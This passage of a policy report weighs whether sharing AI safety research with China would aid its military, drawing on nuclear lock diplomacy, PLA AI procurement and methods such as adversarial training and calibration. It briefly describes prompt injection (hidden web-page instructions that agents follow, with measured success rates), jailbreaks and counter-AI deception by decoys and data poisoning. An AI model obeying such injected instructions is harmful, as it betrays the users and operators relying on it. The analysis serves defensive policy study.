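Hecker recommended cooperation on weapons safety, along with basic science, controlling nuclear materials and converting defence work to civilian uses. The State Department limited the first phase to non-proliferation and nuclear safeguards, meaning systems that account for nuclear material and detect its theft or diversion. Many officials in Washington feared Chinese espionage and suspected China of helping the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing, but their cooperation never extended to locks for nuclear weapons.

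The programme ended after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that China had stolen design information on advanced American warheads. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that the secrets had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. It advised against abandoning scientific contacts because they might be valuable for safety and command and control. Congress and the administration did not follow this advice, and Beijing cut off contact with the American laboratories.

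A later attempt to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 a Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, required a written American statement that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the US nuclear security agency could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Hecker's Chinese counterparts told him that the Cox report had humiliated them at home, where even their relatives believed they had stolen their achievements.

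The US refusal to help did not stop China from making its weapons safer. China claimed to have demonstrated a device with insensitive high explosives in a July 1996 test. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had already helped China with permissive action links (PALs). China's weapons laboratory also built a long partnership with its Russian counterparts, mainly on weapons science. The United States lost influence over Chinese nuclear safety and one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese programme.

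Civilian cooperation was more successful. American laboratories helped Chinese civilian institutes protect nuclear material, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Hecker believes that some of the improvements reached China's military sites through the civilian institutes. Rivalry has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. But in July 2026 NTI helped host an unofficial (Track II) meeting at the centre, where experts from both countries discussed nuclear security.

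### Pakistan and the simpler substitute

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials feared that extremists might seize one. The officials considered sharing PALs with Pakistan but decided against it. ENN's *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, lists among the reasons a legal analysis and some officials' concern that Pakistan might learn too much about American weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) notes that the United States had previously helped both France and Russia with sensitive nuclear security matters.

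Pakistan received simpler aid instead. The Bush administration spent almost $100 million on it over six years, according to Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn listed helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and a training centre that was behind schedule. None of this required Pakistan to show Americans the inside of a warhead. The aid could help guards keep thieves out, but it could not stop anyone who had already obtained a complete weapon from using it.

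It is hard to judge how much the money achieved, because Pakistan would not reveal important details of its arsenal. The same secrecy would have been a greater obstacle to sharing PALs, because American engineers would need to know details of a warhead to fit a Category F lock to it, whereas they could supply a fence without knowing what it protects.

### Trust, law and politics

Ding's explanation fits all four outcomes. The Soviet Union received a simple idea despite the lack of trust. Russian and American scientists trusted each other enough to work on complex devices. The Americans' relations with Chinese and Pakistani scientists were too weak to share the tacit knowledge those devices require. However, these four cases cannot show that trust was decisive, because they also differed in other ways.

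American motives explain little of the variation. Officials wanted to prevent accidents and theft in all four countries, and the $100 million they spent in Pakistan is strong evidence that they cared about the danger there.

The law explains somewhat more, but mainly for Pakistan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, and it counts only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear powers. That excludes Pakistan but includes China, which first tested a bomb in 1964. Russia has the same status as China under the treaty, yet the United States signed a warhead safety agreement with it. The treaty also did not exist when McNaughton spoke in Ann Arbor.

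Another possible explanation is nuclear posture, or how ready a country keeps its weapons for use. Soviet and Russian forces already had many weapons on alert, so better locks were unlikely to make them much readier. China and Pakistan reportedly kept their warheads apart from their missiles, and locks might have encouraged them to keep the two together. This explanation fits the outcomes about as well as Ding's does, and RAND confirms that American policymakers raised this concern about Pakistan. In the Chinese case, however, the officials Hecker dealt with worried about espionage and proliferation.

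China is the hardest case to explain with theories based on American interests. Feaver and Niou (1996) note in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* that denying countries critical materials makes those that build nuclear weapons anyway more likely to have unsafe arsenals. In their model, the United States can condemn such a country in the hope that it disarms, attack it, or accept the weapons and help make them safe.

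The right choice in the model depends partly on American preferences. A "purist" prioritises stopping proliferation, while a "pragmatist" will accept some proliferation in return for safer arsenals. The choice also depends on the other country's size, its friendliness towards the United States, its tolerance of risk and how far its nuclear programme has progressed, from not yet having a weapon to full deployment. With a small enemy such as North Korea, the two sides play a signalling game, in which each acts to influence what the other believes about it. North Korea wants the United States never to attack, and the United States wants North Korea never to deploy a weapon.

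China was too large to attack and had been a nuclear power for decades, so condemnation would not have disarmed it. The model therefore predicted that the United States would help China, but the United States refused to share permissive action links (PALs). Ding attributes the difference to the complexity of the technology and the lack of trust between American and Chinese scientists. RAND similarly holds that a lack of earlier engagement hindered cooperation with both China and Pakistan.

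Hecker's history supports a more political explanation. Chinese scientists first visited Los Alamos in 1978 as part of a delegation touring American laboratories, 14 years before Los Alamos began its programme with Russian weapons laboratories. By 1994 the Chinese laboratory's leaders had visited Los Alamos, invited Hecker back and raised the subject of weapons safety themselves. The scientists were ready to go further than their governments were. Russian and American scientists had one advantage, having measured each other's nuclear tests in a joint experiment in 1988. Even so, trust between scientists seems to have been necessary but not sufficient for sharing complex devices, because politicians in Washington could end the work and, after 1999, so could a general in Beijing.

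### What the recipients feared

The countries that wanted help had their own reasons for caution. David Sanger and William Broad of the New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. The fear was reasonable, because some American locks accept codes that disable the weapon. The sealed, tamper-proof design that protects a lock from thieves also makes it hard for a country that receives one to check for hidden functions.

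Intelligence gathering was a better-documented problem. At Lop Nur, Agnew told his hosts that he was interested in geology, took home pieces of rock and gave them to Los Alamos, which wanted to know how the ground carried the shock of an explosion. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis. One of the three was Danny Stillman, who had led Los Alamos's intelligence division since 1978 (Stillman, 2001, *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman*).

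Stillman made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999. Six came after he retired in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001) reports that Stillman collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists at Chinese weapons facilities. He wrote a 506-page book about what he had learned, and a federal court later upheld the CIA's decision to block 23 sections of it.

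The Chinese hosts knew about the intelligence connections and opened their laboratories anyway. Hecker thinks they were more interested in how American institutions organised research than in particular secrets. China's weapons laboratory later reorganised itself on the American model, with strong basic science, advanced computing and its own graduate school. Visits that revealed no weapon designs may therefore have strengthened China's nuclear programme by showing its scientists how a successful laboratory worked.

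The Americans saw safety as the point of the visits, but their Chinese partners saw it partly as a way to start cooperating on basic science. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the laboratory, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. The laboratory's main job was to maintain nuclear weapons, so cooperation on basic science was more useful to it.

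### How AI differs from a nuclear lock

The nuclear record is most relevant to AI when sharing requires close contact. American and Chinese engineers who tested a powerful model together would face similar problems of secrecy and suspicion, and their work could end just as suddenly after a political scandal. RAND recommends building relationships now so that cooperation is possible later. The Chinese case only partly supports that advice, since 20 years of contact ended after the Cox report.

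The comparison between PALs and AI safety research is weaker when it comes to military gain. A PAL can make commanders more willing to disperse their weapons, but it adds nothing to a warhead's explosive power, whereas many AI safety methods directly improve a system's performance. RAND notes that interpretability research has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers with limited access to advanced chips.

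A closer parallel is the case that led Congress to set up the Cox committee. The American companies Loral and Hughes had their satellites launched on Chinese rockets. After one of the rockets failed in 1996, Loral helped review the accident. Investigators later claimed that Loral's help had significantly improved the reliability of Chinese launch vehicles and, by extension, the guidance of ballistic missiles. Loral paid $14 million to settle, and Hughes was fined $32 million. The companies wanted their satellites to reach orbit safely, but advice that makes a civilian rocket more reliable can do the same for a missile. Work on AI reliability may similarly improve military systems as well as civilian ones.

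AI research is also much more open than nuclear weapons research was. The American government classified the details of PALs and employed or funded most of the people who understood them, so it could decide who received help. Most AI safety research appears in public papers, often with code. Ding's distinction between simple ideas and complex devices still applies to some extent, because training a large model takes know-how that papers leave out. But Chinese laboratories already build some of the world's most advanced AI systems, and their engineers can do much more with a paper than China's weapons scientists could have done with a description of a Category F lock. A government therefore probably can't rely on complexity to keep safety methods from a rival.

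Publishing a method makes the fear of kill switches easier to address, since Chinese engineers can write and test their own code for it without installing anything American. A finished program is harder to check, and a trained model is harder still, because nobody can yet read its parameters well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

Finally, software costs almost nothing to copy. Even with complete plans for a PAL, China would have had to manufacture the locks and fit them to its warheads one at a time. But once its engineers have adapted a piece of AI software, they can install it on thousands of drones. A Category F lock also disables the weapon if anyone tampers with it, whereas engineers can remove safeguards from an AI model they control. The PLA could therefore keep only the parts of a shared safety method that improve performance.

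## What does China's military need that safety research could supply?

How much a shared method strengthens a military depends on what limits that military. Suppose a missile battery can hit a ship only if a sensor detects the ship, software identifies it correctly and a radio link carries its position to the battery. If these steps succeed 40%, 80% and 50% of the time, independently of each other, all three succeed 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 16% of the time. Perfect software would raise that to only 20%, whereas a sensor that detected 80% of ships would double it to 32%. A safety method that improves recognition would therefore help a military with poor sensors very little, but could help a great deal if the sensors were good and the software was unreliable.

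Chinese officers and engineers write in specialist journals about the PLA weaknesses that worry them, and PLA units advertise for the AI products they are willing to pay for. These sources are useful because the PLA does not publish an audit of its weaknesses.

### What Chinese experts said was missing

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on AI and future warfare. He concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Of these, 20 were by authors from the PLA and its academies, 16 by staff of defence companies and institutes, and 12 by academics at universities outside the PLA. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he treated a recommendation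 to develop something as a sign that China lacked it.

Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead in military AI. One group at Tsinghua University wrote that China's was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement.

Many of their doubts about AI would be familiar to a civilian safety researcher. They complained that neural networks cannot explain their recommendations, and that models trained on too little data fail in unfamiliar conditions. They worried about adversarial samples, which are inputs that an opponent designs to make a model err. Some feared that a loss of control could escalate a war, or that autonomous weapons would attack civilians or Chinese troops. They also argued that soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or not at all. If they are right, research that made AI more trustworthy could strengthen the PLA both by improving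 its systems and by making soldiers more willing to use them.

The authors agreed that testing was essential for trust but found the PLA's testing inadequate. Experiments were expensive, nobody could try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and the PLA had no adequate standards for judging the results. Some authors asked for standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, and others for dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. A drone that passes a test alone may still fail in a swarm, so engineers have to test each drone and then the whole swarm. The PLA also lacked common standards for data, algorithms and hardware. Developers worked in "scattered and chaotic conditions", and their systems could not easily operate together.

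Civilian safety researchers study testing and trust, so their work could help the PLA with both. They have less to offer on data, sensors and communications, where the PLA mainly lacked material and equipment. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. China had not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises were less intense than real combat. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label correctly, because the enemy would try to deceive the sensors collecting it.

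The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that domestic sensors were well below the best foreign ones. Others described weak undersea detection and trouble telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters. Drones produced more video than their data links could carry, and jamming could cut the links. Some authors proposed giving drones more autonomy to reduce their dependence on communications. That would make them harder to control remotely, since a drone that has lost its link cannot receive a recall order.

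These articles are evidence of what experts believed, and Bresnick warns that the authors may not have known about China's newest systems. Censorship may also have removed some views. His search paired "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" with terms such as "strategic stability" and "nuclear weapons", so it probably found more authors who worry about escalation than a search for papers on radar or drones would have. Almost all the articles predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

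### Which shortages have eased

The PLA can now get capable language models easily. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and have narrowed the gap with the best Western models. A PLA unit can use these models without the developers' help. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

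The requests continued in 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a report by two US House committees. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacking and defending computer networks. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used the model.

Chinese military researchers have also drawn on American models. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA's intelligence tools very likely include models from Meta and OpenAI alongside Chinese ones. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, a technique called distillation (Baptista, 2026).

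The shortage of computing power has eased less. PLA researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on less powerful Huawei chips, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. But McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, one laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China. WireScreen, a business intelligence company, found that export controls had caused failed tenders and shortages but had not cut the PLA off from American chips.

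Testing has remained a problem for the PLA, which seems to have acquired capable models faster than it learned to test them. In 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese military researchers wrote that a compact DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluations by defence institutes used samples too small for statistical confidence, and their results were hard to reproduce when networks were under stress.

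The PLA was still looking for better sensors and communications in 2023 and 2024, the period Probasco and colleagues studied. Its units asked for software to remove clutter from sensor images, find camouflaged people, detect submarines and pass data between drones. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. These requests show what the PLA wanted, but not whether any supplier delivered it.

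*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul in *Foreign Affairs*, lists classified images of military equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons among the data that military AI needs. The PLA lacks many of these datasets. Civilian safety researchers do not have them either, so they could not publish them even by accident.

The purchasing records also show that distrust of AI has not stopped the PLA from experimenting with it. The PLA published 1,039 notices of AI-related contract awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, according to McFaul and colleagues. The contracts with published prices averaged about $256,000. Probasco and colleagues found that many requests set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying many ideas cheaply. The records do not show which prototypes the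 PLA adopted or how well they worked, so distrust may still be keeping AI out of combat units.

### How an open model reached PLA researchers

Meta's Llama is a well-documented example of open civilian work reaching the PLA. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open-weight language model, by training it further on specialised material. They called the result ChatBIT and designed it to answer military questions and help process intelligence. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

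Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the PLA had no authorisation, but it had little power to enforce the licence because it had released the model publicly. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned company with ties to the PLA, who had used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

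Neither paper is good evidence of military benefit. ChatBIT's developers reported that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance or say whether the PLA had put it into service. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The developers had fine-tuned it on only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, that most large models are trained on.

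Pineau's comparison is somewhat unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than training a model from scratch. Llama already had general language skills, and the dialogues only had to adapt them. An open-weight model can therefore be very useful to a military with little data of its own. But 100,000 dialogues could not have taught ChatBIT much about situations that the PLA has never experienced, and a model that answers questions fluently may still give bad advice in a battle.

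The case shows that PLA researchers can take a free civilian product and build a military prototype on it without anyone's permission. It is weaker evidence about safety research, since a paper on testing or robustness gives readers much less than a finished model does. The PLA also didn't depend on Llama for long. By 2025, its units were asking for DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. If Meta had kept Llama private, the PLA would probably have lost a year or two of experiments with language models, perhaps less.

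### Deceiving an opponent's AI

Counter-AI warfare, the effort to deceive or disable an opponent's AI, makes robustness research especially sensitive. A method that helps a civilian model resist manipulation may also help a weapon ignore a decoy.

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an exercise between two sides, Red and Blue, at the Zhurihe training base in the Gobi Desert. Red's commander set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units, which fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Blue fired on the decoys, revealing where its own guns were, and lost more than half of its fire units.

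The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, divides counter-AI warfare into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. An army can attack data by changing what sensors detect or by feeding false information into an opponent's systems. It can attack algorithms by exploiting weaknesses in how a model reaches its answers. It can attack computing power by destroying data centres and communication links or overloading them with noise.

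The PLA also trains its forces to resist deception. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment had its pilots practise sorting real targets from fake ones. A Chinese study from 2024 proposed a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. Articles reviewed in Bresnick's study had warned that camouflage and false targets could fool Chinese sensors.

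Several Chinese companies sell products for this kind of warfare, including camouflage and inflatable copies of radar vehicles. Others sell software that protects AI models. Tencent Cloud offers red teaming for large models and tools to detect malicious instructions, contaminated data and leaks. Qi'anxin, a cybersecurity company, sells GPT-Guard, which simulates attacks on a model and checks its inputs and outputs for tampering. RealAI's RealSafe automatically builds test cases designed to fool a model and measures how well the model withstands them.

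A bank or hospital that runs a chatbot has good reasons to buy such tools. But engineers who build the tools learn which inputs make models fail, which is also what someone attacking a foreign military's AI needs to know. Defense One therefore argues that the tools also improve China's ability to put pressure on an opponent's algorithms. This is plausible, but Defense One does not report that the PLA has used any of these three products for attack, and a trick that fools a chatbot may not work against a radar. It matters more for decisions about sharing that China already has companies that specialise in testing and protecting models. A foreign paper on the subject would add to what they know, but the PLA would have some expertise to draw on without it.

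If Chinese systems became hard to deceive, decoys would give the United States and Taiwan less protection. Suppose a defender has 10 missile launchers and 30 decoys, and an attacker has 20 missiles, each of which destroys its target. If the attacker cannot tell launchers from decoys, it will destroy 5 launchers on average. If better software correctly rules out 20 of the decoys, only 20 objects remain, and the attacker can destroy all 10 launchers. The defender would then have to spend money on making more convincing decoys, moving its launchers more often or buying more launchers.

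The United States would also benefit, at least in peacetime. The writers Bresnick studied feared that an opponent could contaminate the data behind a military AI system, and that false alarms could threaten stability between nuclear powers. *China's AI Arsenal* warns that some decision-support systems the PLA wants would analyze news and social media, which an opponent might flood with false signals. If a system mistook those signals for preparations for war, it could escalate a crisis. Washington might therefore want China's early-warning systems, but not its missiles, to be hard to fool, though one robustness method could improve both.

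### Would the PLA want controllable AI anyway?

The Chinese Communist Party insists on firm control of the armed forces, so it has its own reasons to want AI that obeys orders. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles published in the newspaper *PLA Daily* from January 2018 to June 2026. The number stating that a human commander keeps final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI grew more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. One article, quoted in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), said that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment".

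Lim counted phrases rather than interpreting each article, and an official newspaper shows what the leadership has approved, not what officers believe or units do. There are some signs that the policy affects practice. Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that Chinese military scientists had built a "virtual commander" to lead simulated wars but confined it to a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its forces.

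If the PLA already wants controllable AI, it would be more likely to use a shared method for stopping or correcting a system, but also more likely to develop one itself, so sharing would give up less lead time. Sharing still carries a risk, because fear of losing control may be one of the things keeping the PLA from fielding autonomous weapons. Some of the writers in Bresnick's study wanted to restrict military AI for that reason, and a reliable way to stop a weapon would weaken their case.

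How well a military can control AI also depends on the people in charge. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes AI as China's substitute for combat experience. Lim connects this to Xi Jinping's purges of the military leadership, arguing that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines can compensate for them. By January 2026, five of the six men Xi had appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, were gone.

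A leader in that position might want AI that he controls and that leaves fewer decisions to his officers. An officer might be able to stop such a system but be afraid to overrule it. *PLA Daily* has warned that commanders may come to depend too much on technology. Defense One reports that Chinese military writers want war games in which officers practise spotting and rejecting bad advice from AI. A published method could give officers a clearer warning when the software's confidence is low, but it could not protect an officer who ignored the software and turned out to be wrong.

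Politics may also corrupt the data. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary of Lim's article, political pressure distorts the information on which the PLA's AI depends. If units exaggerate their success in exercises, a model trained on their reports will overestimate what the units can do. Safety researchers can find odd entries in a dataset, but their methods work poorly when most entries are wrong in the same direction.

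Organisation could limit the PLA as much as technology does. *China's AI Arsenal* cites the war in Ukraine, where training drone operators quickly, planning attacks and avoiding friendly drones have mattered as much as what the drones can do. The PLA would have to develop these skills through practice.

Testing is the main exception. American forces can learn from recent combat how their equipment fails. The PLA has to discover most of its faults through exercises, simulations and tests. Better methods for designing those tests could therefore be more useful to China's military than to America's, even if civilian researchers developed them to make chatbots safer.

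## Which safety methods would also improve weapons?

Three questions are more useful than a safety method's name for judging whether it would improve a weapon. Does the method raise task performance in hostile or unfamiliar conditions? Does it work whatever goal people give the system? Does it carry over from chatbots to the sensors and vehicles that militaries use?

Hostile conditions matter because an opponent in war hides, jams signals and deceives, and making a chatbot more polite doesn't help a weapon cope with any of these. A method's goal matters because some safety work serves a single purpose. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents wouldn't improve a missile, but a method that helps software find tumours in poor scans might also help it find tanks in poor photographs. Whether a method carries over to weapons matters because one designed for a chatbot, which processes text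 on large servers, may not work on a drone, which may have to interpret radar on a small computer with little power.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the method probably brings some military gain. The size of the gain depends on what else limits the military. Even a method that doesn't improve performance can help the military indirectly by encouraging commanders to deploy more systems.

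### Formal verification as a worked example

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, a proof covers every input the specification allows, and a computer can check each step. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the first edition of the expert agreement on research priorities, distinguishes formal verification from validation, which means making sure the finished system meets people's needs.

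The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on a computer may do. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires if the hardware and a few other components work correctly. The proof took about 20 person-years.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then tried the kernel in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) reports that hackers working for the programme could have easily taken over the original helicopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software to isolate the flight controls from less trusted programs. In 2015 the hackers had six weeks and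 access to one part of the system, but they could not reach the flight controls. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes a February 2017 flight during which rogue camera software and an infected USB stick attacked the helicopter's main computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

The answer to all three questions is yes, because the verified software made the helicopter harder to hijack, would have done so on any mission, and worked on a real military aircraft. But it did not help the camera recognise anything. Nobody can prove that a recogniser will always find a tank, because that would require a complete specification of what a tank looks like in every light and from every angle. A verified kernel would help the PLA keep American hackers out of its drones, which is a real loss to the United States if it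 plans to attack them that way. But both countries want to keep out criminals and escaped AI systems, and the same kernel would do that too.

Such proofs have become much cheaper because AI now supplies much of the expert labour that used to be the main obstacle to formal verification. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. These proofs are not directly comparable to the seL4 proof. One of them establishes that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which is much less than proving that a whole kernel does what it should.

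Withholding research on formal verification would therefore achieve little. Anyone has been able to download seL4 since 2014, and the Chinese carmaker NIO uses it in its vehicle software. Chinese AI models will probably be able to write similar proofs soon.

### Adversarial training

A neural network can fail on an input that differs only slightly from one it handles well. Adversarial training prepares a network for this by attacking it while it learns. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a contest between the developer and an opponent:

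min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's parameters. The loss, L, measures how wrong the network's answer is. The opponent picks a change δ from a set S of allowed changes to make the loss as large as possible. The developer picks the parameters that make the average, E, of this worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, the computer searches for a damaging change to each training image in several small steps, then adjusts the parameters to resist it. With the seven steps that Madry and colleagues used, training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

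Adversarial training also makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a standard network correctly classified 95.2% of normal images but only 3.5% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, a network of the same size classified 87.3% and 45.8% correctly. At these rates, adversarial training raises overall accuracy only if an opponent has tampered with more than about 16% of the images. Few civilian systems face that many attacks, but a military system might if the enemy disguised most of its vehicles. The test was harsher than a battlefield in one respect, because the attacker could inspect the network and alter every pixel.

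What a network learns to resist depends on S, the set of attacks it is trained against. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse, so training against jailbreaks uses a set of possible prompts and a loss that measures harmful answers. This training would hardly help a target recogniser, which has no refusals to protect. For camouflage, S would contain physical changes, such as paint or netting, that have to work from different distances and angles. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) reports that stickers on a stop sign made a classifier misread it in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. An army would want to train its target recognisers against physical changes like these.

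*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that a model trained to resist one kind of change to its inputs often doesn't resist others. To train a recogniser against American camouflage, the PLA would therefore need to know how that camouflage looks to its own sensors. A paper can explain the training method without revealing this, so measurements of real camouflage are probably more sensitive than the method. The American military seems to have reached a similar view. In 2021, DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme publicly released its tools for testing defences.

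Prompt injection falls between jailbreaks and camouflage. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a set of such attacks called InjecAgent. Among the 18 models it could compare across several tests, the share of valid responses in which the attack succeeded ranged from 6% to 69%. Defences against these attacks wouldn't help a missile, which doesn't read web pages, but they would help the decision-support systems that the PLA wants for analysing news and social media, just as they would help a civilian assistant.

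### Unfamiliar input and calibrated confidence

A detector of unfamiliar input scores how unusual each input is and flags those above a threshold. Safaei and colleagues built a target recogniser for unknown objects, which shows that the answer to all three questions is yes. The military gain depends partly on what happens after the flag. A drone that ignores flagged objects and attacks the rest wastes fewer missiles and can act without an operator's approval, while one that must refer flagged objects to an operator loses time.

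A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it should be right about 70% of the time when it labels objects with 70% confidence. Calibration helps an army choose targets only if the scores also tend to be higher for correct labels than for wrong ones. A recogniser that is right 80% of the time could give every object a confidence of 80% and be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would give the army no reason to choose one object over another. Suppose a battery has 60 missiles and its software has labelled 100 objects as launchers, of which 80 really are. If it fires at random, it hits 48 launchers on average. If it fires at the 60 objects with the highest scores and 95% of those are launchers, it hits 57.

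*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily measurements can confuse calibration with accuracy. The Brier score, a popular measure, is the average squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and what actually happened. It is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, the average of p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. The second term is small for any highly accurate model. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for the calibration error alone. A paper that reports a better Brier score may therefore describe a more accurate model, which would interest a weapons designer more than a better-calibrated one.

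Basic calibration is also old and easy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) did it by dividing a network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen using data held back from training. An army would need held-back data that resembles the battle, which is hard to get. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that calibration gets worse as inputs move away from the training data. A method that stayed calibrated in unfamiliar conditions would be more useful to the PLA, which has little combat data, than to a hospital with thousands of recent scans.

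### Preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores, so an answer scoring one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Developers then train the original model to produce high-scoring answers. Newer variants skip the reward model, or replace the human raters with an AI model that follows written principles.

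The procedure works for any preferences. RAND calls it directly dual use because it can train a model to uphold freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. An army could use its officers' preferences to reward concise orders or aggressive plans. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, but it opposes stopping their work. It argues that badly aligned chatbots have reportedly driven people to suicide and that autonomous systems could do greater harm.

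Preference training can greatly improve a model's usefulness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The technique also works outside text. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

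Preference training has a serious limit for weapons, however, because people can't judge which of two battle plans would have won as reliably as they can judge which of two summaries is clearer. A model trained on officers' preferences would learn to produce plans that officers like. The method would help more with staff work, such as drafting and translating documents, than with targeting or tactics. Chinese laboratories have also used it for years, so another paper on the basic technique would give them little advantage.

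### Interpretability

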